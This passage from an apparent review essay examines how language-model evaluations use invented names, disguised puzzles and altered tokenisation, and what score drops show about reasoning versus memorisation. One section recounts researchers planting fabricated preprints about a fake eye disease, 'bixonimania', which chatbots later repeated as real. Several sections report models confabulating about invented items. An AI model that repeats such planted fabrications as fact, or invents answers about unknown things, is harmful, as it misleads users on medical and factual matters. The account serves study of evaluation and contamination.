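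Newer work casts doubt on part of this account. Che and Li point out that the earlier experiments pushed the features far beyond their normal values, adding a quantity about twice as large as all the model's activity at that point. A change of that size might affect the answer by a route the model never normally uses. They therefore copied the feature's value from a question about an unknown name into a matching question about a known one, and measured how much of the normal difference in behaviour came with it:

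share transferred = rise in abstention after copying / normal difference in abstention

Suppose a model abstains on 60% of questions about unknown names and 10% of those about known ones. If copying the feature's value raises abstention on known names to 15%, the feature has transferred 5 points of the 50-point gap, or 10%.

For both of the published features, the transferred share was small. The "unknown" feature had a large effect only at values that it never reaches on ordinary questions. A different pattern of activity, which controls refusals in general, did change behaviour at its normal values, so the test can detect an effect. Recognition of unknown names may be spread over many features. Che and Li cite a study of a Qwen model by Vicentino that suggests this. Altering single features did not make the model better at judging when to answer, but disabling several at once made it confabulate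 more.

In *Perfect Detection, Failed Control*, Galeone, Ettorre and colleagues (2026) found a similar gap between recognising an invented name and acting on it. They gave Gemma 2-2B 50 questions about invented things and 50 about real ones. A simple classifier using the model's activations separated the two sets perfectly from the fifth of 26 layers onwards. In a larger set, the model still made up answers to about 70% of the questions about invented things.

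The perfect score is less impressive than it sounds because many of the names, such as Norlandia, are obviously made up. The input embeddings of the names were enough to classify 83% of the items correctly, so much of the signal may reflect rare or odd word pieces. But the activations also separated obscure real things from well-known ones almost perfectly, which supports the interpretation in *Graded Entity-Familiarity Readouts in Language Models* (2026) that the signal measures how familiar a name is, not whether a claim is true.

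Galeone and colleagues then tried to make the model act on the signal. Strengthening the pattern that best separated their two sets made confabulation more common. Strengthening a second pattern, based on the words that typically open a cautious answer, reduced confabulation from about 70% to 40%. Shifting this second pattern slightly towards the one that produces refusals worked better. On new questions, the model then refused 73% of those with obviously invented names and 60% of those with plausible ones, such as the Treaty of Valmora. It wrongly refused only one of 55 questions with real names. These figures are rough because there were so few questions, and the model is very small by current standards.

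## Does the drop come from the odd form of the test?

The odd form of the test may cause some of the drop, but it can't explain the largest drops. Besides being absent from the training data, an invented name is split into more tokens than a real one and may sound implausible, and the text around it may read strangely. Any of these other differences could lower a model's score even if memorisation played no part. In *MemoReason*, the overall familiarity gaps ranged from 1.3 to 5.3 points, so even a slight effect of this kind would matter.

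### How a tokeniser cuts up a made-up word

Most tokenisers use byte-pair encoding. To build one, a program starts with single characters, finds the two pieces that most often occur side by side in a large collection of text, and joins them into a new piece. It repeats this many thousands of times. A made-up word stays in fragments because its parts seldom occurred side by side in that text.

*Pseudowords as probes* (Chen, Loca and colleagues, 2026) gives examples from GPT-4o, whose tokeniser keeps the real word "glass" whole but cuts the made-up Italian word "silargloipe" into "sil", "arg", "lo" and "ipe". Such splitting can hurt a model's performance in at least three ways.

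Unfamiliar symbols make the input longer. When Thimmaiah and colleagues replaced ordinary programming symbols with Caucasian Albanian letters, the median short program grew from 81 to 142 tokens, and the median random program from 9,183 to 19,016. Longer text gives the model more chances to make mistakes. If its reasoning also gets longer, the model may reach its token limit, as Gemini 3.1 Pro sometimes did when planning with random strings.

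The pieces may also carry no useful information. None of the four pieces of "silargloipe" gives a clue like the one in "mesetta", another made-up word, which GPT-4o's tokeniser cuts into "mes" and "etta". In Italian, *-etta* is a real ending for small things. Some cuts mislead the model. Chen and colleagues cite work by Haslett in which models judged the French verb form "entrons" to be unlike "portons" and "sortons". All three end in *-ons*, but the tokeniser had put the ending of "entrons" inside the piece "rons".

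Copying may also get harder. To repeat a name split into four tokens, a model has to predict all four correctly, and several token sequences can spell the same name. In *Say Anything but This*, Ayoobi, Armstrong and Mukherjee (2026) asked openly available models to replace marked words in news articles. In some of the roughly 11,000 attempts, the model wrote the same word again using different tokens, such as "J", "ub" and "ilee" instead of "Jub" and "ilee". Ayoobi and colleagues think the models treated a new sequence of tokens as a new word. They report that blocking these alternative sequences often made the models produce a different word. The words were all real, so the experiment doesn't show how often models garble invented names.

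These effects are hard to separate from unfamiliarity itself, because tokenisers split rare words into more tokens. *LLMs are not stochastic parrots* (2026) uses the number of tokens as an easy way to estimate how much similar text a model saw in training. If models make more mistakes on names with more tokens, either the splitting or the unfamiliarity could be the cause. To separate them, an experiment has to change one and hold the other fixed.

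### Familiar words in odd pieces

In *Broken Tokens?*, Zheng, Liu and colleagues (2025) kept the wording of prompts the same but changed how it was split into tokens. For example, "cat" can reach a model as "c" and "at" instead of as one token. They split prompts from 20 benchmarks either at random or into single letters, and gave them to three models that had never trained on text split this way. The table shows the average share of its normal score that each model kept.

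| Model | Random cuts (%) | Single letters (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen-2.5-7B | 93.4 | 90.8 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 87.7 | 79.4 |
| OLMo-2-7B | 73.1 | 62.0 |

Extra pieces evidently don't stop a model from understanding a text, and the models with the best normal scores coped best. But a model that keeps 93% of its normal score can still lose a lot. On GSM8K, the school mathematics problems, random cuts lowered Qwen's score by 6.1 points, which is more than any model's overall gap in *MemoReason*, and OLMo's by 23.1. The percentages also include marks that a model could get by guessing. On one set of science questions, most of which have four options, OLMo's score fell from 77% to about 40%, so it kept about half its marks but much less than half its advantage over guessing.

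These losses are probably larger than those invented names would cause. Zheng and colleagues changed the cuts throughout the prompt, whereas a made-up name affects only a few words, and they found that finer cuts generally did more harm. But their experiment measures only the harm from the extra pieces, because a model can still recognise "cat" in two pieces, while it has nothing to recognise in "silargloipe".

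That loss in performance also depends on the kind of model and the language. Base models, which have not been trained to follow instructions, produced garbled words such as "haviin" after reading text split into single letters. Zheng and colleagues found signs that models treat the unusual splits as misspellings, which base models imitate. A follow-up on 27 languages, *Language Models are not Equally Robust to Non-Canonical Tokenization across Languages* (2026), reports that the effect varies by language. A result from testing a chatbot on English names may therefore not hold for a base model or for Finnish.

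Researchers can also invent a word that never passes through a tokeniser. A token enters a model as a long list of numbers, called its embedding. *How Do Language Models Represent and Use Phonological Information for Allomorph Selection?* (2026) describes nonce words that exist only as embeddings. Each one lay about as far from the average embedding of a group of real words as those words did, but did not closely resemble any single token. Models had to choose between "a" and "an" for each nonce word. They almost always chose "a" when it was close to the average for words that start with a consonant, and mostly chose "an" when it was close to the vowel average. So a model can treat a new token sensibly, at least when its embedding contains the relevant information. However, choosing an article is a very easy task, and the method requires access to the model's weights.

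### Do extra tokens explain the drops on disguised problems?

Khouja and colleagues checked whether the odd form of their disguised language puzzles caused the drop, using Aya-23-35B, a model trained for 23 languages. They either put a dash between all the letters of the puzzle language or made each letter a separate token, so the model received the original and disguised versions in pieces of the same size.

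| | Normal tokens | Dashes between letters | Single letters |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original puzzles | 0.087 | 0.051 | 0.053 |
| Disguised puzzles | 0.050 | 0.045 | 0.035 |
| Gap | 0.037 | 0.006 | 0.018 |

They conclude that tokenisation alone doesn't explain the drop, because neither change raised the score and the disguised puzzles remained harder under all three conditions. The figures are too weak to support this. Aya solved fewer than one in ten of the original puzzles, so its score had little room to fall. The gap also nearly closed with dashes, which reduced the score on the original puzzles to 0.051, almost exactly the score on disguised puzzles without dashes.

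This doesn't prove that tokenisation caused the drop either. Aya may recognise an Italian word by its usual tokens but not when dashes separate the letters. In that case the dashes kept it from using what it learned about Italian, which is what the disguise is meant to do. Both explanations predict that the gap will shrink.

The changes also led to more answers that the scoring software couldn't read, about 290 out of 10,765, up from 32. These are too few to explain much of the fall unless most of them would have been correct. A more informative test would use a stronger model that still reads separated letters well, so that the dashes would equalise the tokens without making the language hard to recognise.

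Thimmaiah and colleagues ran a cleaner check, but only on one small model, GPT-4o-mini. They replaced the Caucasian Albanian letters with other unusual symbols, each of which is a single token for that model. Accuracy was 8.4% with the original letters and 7.0% with the replacements. These scores are near the floor too, but the replacements also didn't help when the model reasoned step by step. Accuracy was then 21.8% with the letters and 19.3% with the replacements, compared with 65% for ordinary symbols. Extra tokens therefore can't account for this drop. The model may still have had little practice with the replacements, since a single-token symbol can be rare in the training data.

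Extra tokens are a poor explanation for the large drops. Some of the best evidence against this explanation comes from tests that weren't designed to check it. Swapping the meanings of "+" and "−" leaves a program's tokens unchanged, yet it lowered most models' performance more than strange letters did. In the tests with game rules, dictionary words lowered performance more than random strings did, although a tokeniser would normally cut random strings into more pieces. Invented names did not lower performance when Gu and colleagues supplied the right documents. Extra tokens could still explain gaps of a few points, such as those in *MemoReason*.

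### When odd strings are easier

In tasks about letters, a string can be easier for a model when it is split into smaller pieces. In *SyntaxBench*, Larni, Nahed and colleagues (2026) tested eight openly available models on English words and random strings of the same length, using five tasks such as counting letters and identifying palindromes. A sixth task used long documents. Only 25 of the 197 comparisons between English and random material showed a clear difference, and the random strings were easier in 23 of them.

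Larni and colleagues attribute this to the size of the tokens. Tokens averaged 3.2 letters in English words and 1.9 in random strings, so more of the individual letters in a random string are visible to the model. For example, Gemma4-31B, whose tokeniser splits "undeclared" into "unde", "cl" and "ared", counted eleven letters in the word instead of ten. Without extended reasoning, accuracy at counting letters fell from 98% for English words of one token to 46% for words of six tokens or more.

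That decline is weaker evidence than it looks, because words with more tokens usually have more letters to count. Performance was better on random strings than on English words with the same number of tokens, but the random strings would also have been shorter, since their tokens are smaller. Comparing only strings that match in both letters and tokens would help separate the effect of length from the effect of token count.

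Zheng and colleagues give more direct evidence, since they changed only the tokens. Cutting words into single letters raised Llama-3.1-8B's accuracy at counting letters from 66.5% to 73.5%. For sums with ten-digit numbers, they grouped the digits in threes from the right, as people do with commas, instead of from the left, as the tokeniser does. Accuracy rose from 36.5% to 70.2%.

Tokenisation can hide a familiarity gap as well as create one. The disguised language puzzles depend on letters, so smaller tokens might have made them slightly easier and partly offset the loss of knowledge. In altered mathematics problems, the new number can be split into different groups of digits from the original. Larni and colleagues advise evaluators to report results separately for items with different numbers of tokens. This takes little effort and would catch both kinds of error.

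### Implausible names, incoherent worlds and strange wording

A model could also do worse because the invented material seems wrong in some way. This is hard to measure, and the usual method is to ask people.

Jung and Gonen had two fluent English speakers rate invented and rare real items from 1 to 5 for plausibility and specificity. A plausible item looked well formed and not like an error. A specific item sounded like the name of a particular thing ("1920 War of Southern Sea") rather than a general description ("War in Europe"). The last column shows how far the two raters agreed, where 0 is the agreement expected by chance and 1 is perfect agreement.

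| | Invented | Rare real | Agreement |
|---|---|---|---|
| Terms, plausibility | 3.89 | 3.50 | 0.06 |
| Terms, specificity | 3.06 | 3.25 | 0.40 |
| Events, works and places, plausibility | 3.71 | 4.29 | 0.32 |
| Events, works and places, specificity | 2.64 | 3.62 | 0.55 |

Only the last difference is statistically clear. Jung and Gonen conclude that their invented terms are about as plausible as rare real ones, but the raters hardly agreed on how plausible the terms were, and they saw only ten real terms and twelve real events, works or places. With so little data, the study could easily have missed a difference.

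The vagueness of the invented events matters more. If an event's name sounds like a general description, a model may reasonably describe that kind of event, and the scorer may count the answer as confabulation.

In this kind of test, implausible names would make models look more careful than they are. Jung and Gonen found that models were slightly more likely to confabulate about invented items that looked more plausible, such as those that closely resembled a real term. The correlation between confabulation and the probability a language model assigned to the name was weak (0.19), but it had the same sign in all seven models they examined. In a reasoning test, implausible names would more likely make models look worse.

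People's ratings may also be a poor guide to what a model associates with a name, because a made-up word that suggests a meaning to people may have a different association for a model, or none. Chen and colleagues used data from 60 Italian speakers who saw a real word, such as *alcolismo* (alcoholism), and chose which of two made-up words seemed closer to it in meaning. Five language models matched an individual participant's choice between 48.5% and 58.8% of the time, when chance would give 50%. A much simpler program that adds up all the overlapping groups of letters in a word matched 66.3% of the time. When the task was to match one made-up word to one of two real words, most of the language models did better than chance and about as well as the simple program. Chen and colleagues suggest that tokenisation may be one reason for the poor match in the first task.

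Incoherence is easier to prevent because software can check for much of it. It may also matter less than expected. Gu and colleagues shifted dates forward by 39 years, so anything that happened after 1987 is dated later than 2026, yet models with the right documents did no worse in that world.

Strange wording seems more harmful. Accuracy fell sharply when *GSM-Symbolic* added clauses such as the one about the small kiwis, but the drop may have come mostly from ambiguous wording, since it nearly vanished when the added clauses were clearly irrelevant. Artificial wording may also make a model suspect that it is being tested.

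### Do people stumble over the same disguise?

Khouja and colleagues tested 172 people to find out whether the disguise alone makes a puzzle harder. All were university graduates who spoke only English. The team gave each person one puzzle, chosen at random, and between 30 and 45 minutes to solve it. The six puzzles were meant for pupils aged 10 to 14, but the adults averaged only 21.7% on the originals and 16.0% on the disguised versions. Guessing would give about 9%.

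The 5.7-point difference is barely significant on one test (p = 0.041) and not quite significant on another (p = 0.059). The margin of error runs from no loss to about 12 points. People did slightly better on the disguised versions of two of the six puzzles and much worse on one, but only about 14 people attempted each version. With scores this spread out, a trial would need about 350 people to have an 80% chance of detecting a six-point loss.

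Khouja and colleagues suggest two reasons for the loss. People may have tried less hard when the text looked stranger, and those with disguised puzzles did spend slightly less time on them, although this could be chance. Knowing English may also have helped with some of the original puzzles. One includes the Latin words *populum* and *urbs*, which resemble "population" and "urban". This second reason is a small familiarity effect in people, so the trial doesn't measure the effect of odd spelling alone.

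On the same puzzles, the models lost 8.6 percentage points on average. The reasoning models lost 5.8, about the same as people. If these figures are right, odd appearance could account for all of the reasoning models' loss on these puzzles and about two thirds of the average model's. But an appendix to the same paper gives the average model's loss as 12.8 points, from 27.8% to 15.0%, which is more than twice the human loss. As a share of their original scores, people lost about a quarter, while the models lost either a fifth or nearly half, depending on which figures one uses.

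The trial also provides little evidence about the puzzles with the largest drops. The team chose languages that Google Translate couldn't help with, so the models probably had little knowledge of them to lose. Strange spelling can't explain a drop as large as the one on the Japanese puzzle unless people would find disguised Japanese far more confusing than disguised Kabyle.

### Controls for a sound study

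No single control covers all of these threats. The most useful design tests the familiar and invented versions with both normal tokens and tokens of equal size, and has people attempt both versions. The table lists the main threats with a control for each.

| What might distort the score | Control |
|---|---|
| More tokens in the invented version | Count the tokens in both versions and compare pairs with equal counts, or choose replacements that are single tokens |
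| Uninformative or misleading pieces | Cut the familiar version into pieces of the same size, after checking that the model can still read it |
| Reasoning that reaches the token limit | Raise the limit, and report unfinished answers separately from wrong ones |
| Slips in copying unfamiliar names | Include questions that only require the model to copy a name from the text |
| One unlucky choice of names | Use several disguises for each item and report the spread, since some disguises of Khouja and colleagues' Navajo puzzle raised scores |
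| Implausible or vague names | Have several people rate invented and rare real names without knowing which are which, and check that they agree |
| An incoherent world | Check dates, sums and family relations with software, then have people solve a sample |
| Strange wording | Write both versions from the same template, so that they differ only in the invented parts |
| A disguise that makes the problem harder for anyone | Assign people at random to one version, using problems they can solve and enough people to detect a loss as large as the models' |
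| Scores too low to fall | Choose problems that the model solves about half the time in their familiar form |

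## Does invented material keep memory out?

Invented material keeps memory out only partly and temporarily. A model can still use stored knowledge if it recognises the familiar problem behind a disguise, which is called re-identification. An invented item also stops being new once it is online, because later models can train on it and chatbots can find it by searching.

### Reading a text without its content words

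Most disguises replace some words and leave the sentences around them intact. In *The Astonishing Ability of Large Language Models to Parse Jabberwockified Language*, Lupyan and Yang (2026) tested how much those sentences reveal. A program replaced almost every noun, verb, adjective and adverb in a text with an invented word. It kept the grammatical endings, punctuation, capital letters, numerals and small words such as "the" and "with". For example, "A boy walked into a store to buy some gum" became "A throse clirsed into a ghoathe to glarn some scrill".

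Lupyan and Yang asked GPT-5.1 to translate 150 such passages from podcasts, screenplays and fiction into ordinary English. They scored each translation by using a program to represent the meaning of the translation and the original as lists of numbers, then comparing the lists. The average similarity was 0.59, where 1 would be a perfect match. Similarity to a random other passage of the same genre averaged 0.43, so the model was recovering something specific to each text and not just writing text typical of the genre. Scores in this middle range are hard to interpret, though. They found that a translation with the right gist and many wrong details can score about the same as one with the wrong gist and a few right details.

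The best translations were very close to the originals. One nonsense sentence was about "Wourge Phrear-gwurr, who sproles into an ghitch flount with his crurp". The model translated this as a man named Chow moving into an apartment building with his wife. In the original, which came from an unpublished student essay, Chow Mo-wan moves into an apartment with his spouse.

The model couldn't have inferred the name Chow from grammar, which may suggest only that somebody is moving somewhere with somebody. Although the essay was new to the model, it probably recognised the subject, the famous film *In the Mood for Love*, and remembered that the main character is called Chow Mo-wan.

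Lupyan and Yang also compared nine pairs of passages on matching topics. One passage in each pair came from a source in the model's training data, such as Wikipedia, and the other was an unpublished student essay. Similarity averaged 0.69 for the passages from training and 0.61 for the essays. The difference could be due to chance, but nine pairs are too few to rule out a real one. The essay about Chow scored 0.92, compared with 0.54 for the Wikipedia passage on the same topic. But the only text that the model recovered completely, with a score of 0.99, was an excerpt from *Great Expectations*, which was certainly in its training data.

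The team then removed more of the text's structure to find out which clues the model was using:

| Version of the 150 passages | Similarity to the original |
|---|---|
| "BLANK" in place of every content word | 0.592 |
| Nonce words (the standard version) | 0.589 |
| Nonce words, only full stops as punctuation | 0.560 |
| Nonce words also for auxiliary verbs | 0.558 |
| Nonce words also for auxiliary verbs and prepositions | 0.499 |
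| Nonce words, no capital letters or numerals | 0.476 |

Surprisingly, the model did as well on average with "BLANK" everywhere (first row) as with nonce words, though it couldn't see which words were repeated. The results varied more with "BLANK", and some passages became unrecoverable while others were recovered better. Removing capitals and numerals hurt recovery most, but Lupyan and Yang removed both at once, so it's unclear which mattered more.

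People can sometimes recover meaning in this way by inference rather than memory. In an earlier experiment that Lupyan and Yang describe, 38% of adults who had been through a long nonsense story correctly chose "an insect" as the meaning of "stronk", which stood for "cricket", by inferring it from how the word was used. None of those who hadn't seen the story chose correctly. Recovering meaning is a problem for a test of reasoning only if the model uses the structure to identify a particular thing it learned about in training, and then uses what it learned about that thing.

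A test that keeps the original sentences, as *MemoReason* does with its Wikipedia introductions, risks letting a model recognise the subject. Writing new sentences reduces this risk. So does deleting any page whose subject a model can guess, as Gu and colleagues did, but a stronger model may recognise pages that the first one missed. Lupyan and Yang report that only reasoning models did well on their task, and that Gemini 3 Pro was the best of those they tried. Evaluators should therefore repeat the check whenever they test a stronger model.

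### Recognising a disguised planning task

Gemini 3.1 Pro solved nearly as many planning tasks with random strings as with ordinary names, but its written reasoning shows that it sometimes recognised the domain. Corrêa and colleagues found that in one domain it described the rules as pushing boxes around a grid and identified the puzzle as Sokoban. It consistently recognised four of the eight domains and never the other four. The table shows how many of the 45 tasks in each domain it solved.

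| Domain | Ordinary names | Random strings |
|---|---|---|
| *Recognised* | | |
| Blocksworld (stacking blocks) | 34 | 31 |
| Floortile (painting floor tiles) | 25 | 18 |
| Sokoban (pushing boxes) | 15 | 14 |
| Transport (deliveries by truck) | 30 | 34 |
| **Total** | **104** | **97** |
| *Not recognised* | | |
| Childsnack (making sandwiches) | 44 | 40 |
| Miconic (running a lift) | 36 | 35 |
| Rovers (exploring a planet) | 16 | 15 |
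| Spanner (tightening nuts) | 45 | 44 |
| **Total** | **141** | **134** |

If recognition had helped the model, its loss should have been smaller in the domains it recognised. It lost seven tasks in each group, or 7% of those it had solved in the recognised domains and 5% of those it had solved in the others. These figures support Corrêa and colleagues' conclusion that the model's ability can't be reduced to recalling familiar domains.

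However, the comparison is rough. Floortile alone lost seven tasks and Transport gained four, so a different choice of domains could have changed the result. A model may also recognise a puzzle without writing that it has. A direct test would give the model the domain's real name in half of the runs. If the name didn't change its score, recognising the domain would be of little help.

The model can't have recalled the plans themselves, because Corrêa and colleagues generated new tasks. At most, it recalled a method. In Blocksworld, for example, the model often puts every block on the table and then builds the required stacks, which is a well-known strategy.

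### Is translating back a kind of reasoning?

A model that recognises a disguised problem can translate it into the familiar version, solve that, and translate the answer back. In their drawing task, Wu and colleagues blocked one way of doing this by not letting models use ready-made functions such as `rotate`. With such a function, a model could draw an ordinary house and have the software turn it upside down.

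I think whether translating back counts as reasoning depends on what the model gets from memory. Suppose a model works out from the rules of a planning task that "zt81" must mean "put down". It still has to find a plan and write every step correctly in the invented vocabulary. People solve many new problems by noticing that they resemble old ones, and it would be odd to call this reciting.

A model may, however, recognise a disguised language puzzle as Somali. If it can also undo the spelling changes, it can translate the sentences from its knowledge of Somali without working out the grammar, which is the skill the puzzle was meant to test. Recognition does the most harm to a test when the model has memorised the answer along with the problem. It can also lead the model to a wrong answer, as with the altered riddles, where models recognised the original and gave its answer to a question that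 no longer had a trick.

### Checking a disguise by removing the examples

Khouja and colleagues checked their disguises by removing the translated examples that a solver needs. Without these examples, GPT-4o and Llama-3.3-70B could solve almost none of the disguised puzzles. On the longer answers, which make up 72% of the total and are hard to guess, both models scored 1%. With the original spelling, GPT-4o got 7% of these longer answers right and Llama got 2%.

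So with the disguise, GPT-4o could not simply translate from its own knowledge. But the control can't rule out that the model recognises the disguised language in the full puzzle, because it removes the text that could help identify it. Lupyan and Yang found that translations improved as the model received more of a passage, and a full language puzzle contains much more text than a question alone. Khouja and colleagues also left loanwords and the names of people, gods and sacred places unchanged, and any of these might point to a region.

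GPT-4o and Llama-3.3-70B aren't reasoning models either, so they are probably worse than newer models at recognising a disguised language. A more informative test would be to give a strong reasoning model the complete disguised puzzle and ask it to name the language. Puzzles whose language it identified could then be scored separately, as with the planning domains.

### How an invented disease got into chatbots

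In early 2024, Almira Osmanovic Thunström, a medical researcher at the University of Gothenburg, and her team invented bixonimania, an eye condition supposedly caused by blue light from screens. They wanted to show students how text from the web ends up in a language model's answers. According to Smithsonian magazine's *Scientists Invented a Disease to Test Whether A.I. Knew It Was Fake*, which draws on an investigation by the journal *Nature*, the team published two blog posts and two preprints (papers posted online without peer review).

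The preprints contained many signs that they were invented. The lead author's name means roughly "lying loser", the funders included the "Galactic Triad", and one paper stated that it was entirely made up. Someone who only skimmed an abstract might still have been fooled. *Bixonimania* (2024) describes a randomised trial in which half of fifty participants received twelve hours of blue light a day for four weeks. The only obvious error is the wavelength, 500 to 700 nanometres, which runs from green to red rather than blue.

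In April 2024 Microsoft's Copilot called bixonimania "an intriguing and relatively rare condition", and Google's Gemini attributed it to too much blue light. Some of this might have been confabulation, since models often describe invented terms that appear nowhere online. Better evidence comes from conversations in which the user never mentioned the name. In Scientific American's *This researcher made up a disease to test AI. It failed miserably*, Osmanovic Thunström recalls describing pink eyelids to a chatbot. It first suggested conjunctivitis and allergies, and named bixonimania only after she had ruled out other causes and mentioned long hours at a screen. The chatbot could hardly have produced that word by chance, so it must have got it from the planted texts.

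It is less clear how the word reached the chatbots. Osmanovic Thunström had aimed at Common Crawl, a huge public archive of web pages that developers use for training. But the first answers came within weeks, and developers usually stop collecting training data months before they release a model, so the early answers probably came from live web searches, which she also mentions as a route. For evaluators, this means a test item can stop being new on the day it goes online, long before anyone trains a model on it.

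*Clinical and Dermoscopic Evaluation of Periorbital Melanosis and Its Psychological Impact* (Banchhor, Gupta and Mahendra, 2024), a study of 250 patients with dark circles under their eyes, appeared in a peer-reviewed journal in November 2024. It described bixonimania as an emerging form of the condition and cited a fake preprint. Osmanovic Thunström believes this mention made chatbots treat the disease as better established, which is plausible, but she gives no measurements. The journal retracted the article on 30 March 2026. The notice, *Retraction* (Banchhor, Gupta and Mahendra, 2026), gives the reason as three irrelevant references, one of them to a fictitious disease, and records that the article's authors disagree with the decision. On 10 April the preprint server withdrew *Bixonimania* (Izgubljenovic, Thurberg and Deep, 2024) as fabricated.

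Tangermann reports in *Researchers Invented a Fake Disease to Trick AI* that in March 2026 ChatGPT described bixonimania to *Nature* as probably a made-up or fringe label, then treated it as real a few days later. Since then the hoax has had wide press coverage and a Wikipedia page. A chatbot that calls bixonimania fake today may be repeating that coverage, so a correct answer no longer shows that it can recognise an invented disease.

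### How published test items age

Invented items can enter training data without anyone planting them there. Jean Berko's "wug" is now in many linguistics textbooks, so a model that answers "wugs" may have memorised the answer from her study. Wu and colleagues put all their test data, prompts and model responses online in 2023, so a model trained in 2026 may well have been trained on text about ThonPy. Even in 2023, they admitted that they could never be certain how rare their changed conditions were in training data. Someone had probably posted code for drawing a house on its side. They therefore note that the true gap could be larger than the one they measured.

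The effect of a leak depends on what leaks. If the questions appear online with their answers, a model can memorise them. If a question is about something that doesn't exist, the name alone is enough to spoil it, especially on a page that says the thing is invented. The kind of task can leak too. A developer could train a model on millions of sums in base 9 or thousands of disguised planning tasks, none of which is in any published test. The model would then really be better at base 9, but a test in base 9 would no longer show how well it handles an unfamiliar rule.

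### Ways to keep items new

The most practical remedy is to generate new items from the same templates. Once Khouja and colleagues had written their spelling rules, a program could produce more disguises with little extra work, and they used 30 per puzzle when they removed the examples. Memorised answers don't work on new items, but the template stays the same, and Lupyan and Yang's results suggest that a strong model may recognise a text from its sentence structure whatever names it uses. A few of the language puzzles also allow fewer than six disguises, so their supply of new versions soon runs out. New versions may also differ in difficulty, so scores may change from one year to the next even if the models haven't.

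Evaluators can also keep the items private. This protects against training on web pages, but it also prevents outsiders from looking for faulty questions. Such questions can survive careful correction, as they did in *MemoReason*. When the model runs on its developer's computers, every question passes through them, so the evaluator has to trust the developer not to keep the questions.

A canary string is a long random code that evaluators put in every file of a test. Developers can search their training data for the code and remove any file that contains it. Evaluators can also give a model the first half of the code. If the model supplies the rest, that is strong evidence that it trained on a file containing the code. The method depends on developers filtering their data and on nobody copying the questions without the code. A canary string in the bixonimania preprints wouldn't have helped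 much, because the journal article that repeated the name of the disease would have had no reason to repeat the code.

The last option is to search again later, because an exact-match search shows only that a name was absent from one collection on one date. A web search for bixonimania at the start of 2024 should have found nothing, but the same search that May would have found the preprints. Evaluators who use fabricated premises should therefore repeat the search just before each test and record the date. They can't search the training data of most leading models, because developers keep it secret, and searching for a name won't find a paraphrase of the question.

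I would rely mainly on regenerating the items, with a small private set as a check. If the same program produces both the published and the private items, they should be about equally hard. A model that does clearly better on the published items was probably trained on them, and the evaluator can retire those items. This comparison won't detect training on the general kind of task, which would raise both scores equally. To detect that, evaluators have to invent a new kind of task.

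## What does a drop or a pass prove about reasoning?

Several different weaknesses can lower a model's score on invented items, so a drop does not by itself show that the model wasn't reasoning. A pass proves more, but only about the kind of item tested.

The argument from a drop usually goes like this:

1. The model scores lower on invented items than on their familiar twins.
2. Both versions need the same reasoning and are equally hard.
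3. Anything that reasons by a general method would do equally well on both.
4. So the model has no general method, and it answers the familiar items from memory.

A large paired test can establish that the score really fell. It is harder to show that the versions are equally difficult, as the trial with 172 people and disguised language puzzles illustrates. The weakest inference is that memorisation explains the drop. Wu and colleagues concluded only that models both reason and recite, because the models they tested beat guessing on most of the changed tasks.

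### Three explanations for the same drop

A model's score may drop because it had stored the answers to many familiar items and can't rely on them for the invented versions. This is a good explanation when a model solves a famous puzzle but fails at a trivial variation. If it is right, many of the wrong answers should be the correct answers to the familiar versions, which happened with the altered riddles but hardly ever in *MemoReason*.

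The model may instead have a general skill that works better on familiar content. People, too, can follow an argument about landlords and tenants but lose track of the same argument about vons and daxes. If so, the model's performance should drop moderately, and it should make ordinary mistakes that don't particularly favour the familiar answer.

The model may also have the skill but score lower because the invented version adds a task it is bad at, such as copying a name split into four tokens. Psychologists call this an auxiliary task demand, or side demand. If it caused the drop, the score should recover when the added task is removed.

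Two accuracy scores can't separate these explanations. Let *g* be the share of problems that a model can solve by a general method, *m* the share of the remaining familiar problems that it answers from memory, and *b* the share of the solvable problems on which the invented form defeats the method. Then

familiar score = *g* + (1 − *g*)*m*

invented score = *g*(1 − *b*)

Suppose a model scores 90% on the original problems and 60% on the invented versions. Both of the following accounts fit these scores exactly. If the invented form does no harm (*b* = 0), the model can solve 60% of the problems by the general method and gets the other 30 points from memory. If memory contributes nothing (*m* = 0), the model can solve 90% of the problems by the general method but fails on a third of them when they are in the invented form.

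### Competence and performance

Cognitive scientists describe this as the difference between competence and performance. Millière and Rathkopf (2024), in *Anthropocentric bias in language model evaluation*, define performance as how closely a system's behaviour meets a standard of success, and competence as its capacity to meet that standard under ideal conditions. A student can perform well without competence by cheating, or know the material and still fail because of nerves. Millière and Rathkopf complain that researchers readily doubt whether a model's good score shows competence, but seldom consider that a model with a bad score may still have some competence.

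One example is a small network trained to add numbers as on a clock face, where 9 plus 5 makes 2. The network developed a general method, but its memorised answers kept causing errors on new sums until further training removed those answers. A network can evidently hold memorised answers and a general method at the same time.

Hu and Frank (2024), in *Auxiliary task demands mask the capabilities of smaller language models*, tested the effect of side demands by giving models the same problems in a more and a less demanding format. For number puzzles, for example, a model either had to write the answer or only had to assign the right option a higher probability than the wrong ones. The more demanding format lowered scores, especially for smaller models. A hard format can therefore exaggerate the difference between a weak model and a strong one.

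But researchers can blame almost any failure on a side demand. To support that explanation, they have to show that the model fails at the side demand on its own and succeeds at the main task without that demand. A dispute about letter puzzles shows how difficult this is.

### Analogies in a scrambled alphabet

The puzzles come from the cognitive scientist Douglas Hofstadter. The solver sees how one string of letters changes and has to change another string in the same way. The scrambled alphabet in the table is the one that Hodel and West used, and the prompt always includes it in full. It begins:

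"x y l k w b f z t n j r q a" (then *h*, *v*, *g*, *m* and eight more)

| Alphabet | Example | String to change | Expected answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Normal, one step | a b c d → a b c e | i j k l | i j k m |
| Scrambled, one step | x y l k → x y l w | t n j r | t n j q |
| Scrambled, two steps | x y l k → x y l b | t n j r | t n j a |

In the second row, *w* follows *k* and *q* follows *r* in the scrambled alphabet. A model that reverted to the normal alphabet would answer "t n j s".

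The dispute began with Webb, Holyoak and Lu (2022), in *Emergent Analogical Reasoning in Large Language Models*. They gave GPT-3 and 57 students puzzles in the normal alphabet. GPT-3 did better overall, and it tended to do worse on the same types of puzzle as the students. On grids of digits that the team designed to be new, GPT-3 beat the average of 40 students. They concluded that it had acquired a general ability to solve analogies without being trained on them. The result on the digit grids held up when de Varda, Saponaro and Marelli (2025), in *Emergent Analogical Reasoning in Large Language Models*, repeated the experiment with Mixtral-8x7B, an openly available model.

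In *Response*, Hodel and West (2023) objected that GPT-3's training data might have included similar letter puzzles, since these are discussed on the web. They scrambled the alphabet and used two-step changes. GPT-3 then scored below 10% on four of the six puzzle types, while 121 students still did well. It handled only removing a repeated letter and sorting, two tasks where every letter of the answer is already in the string.

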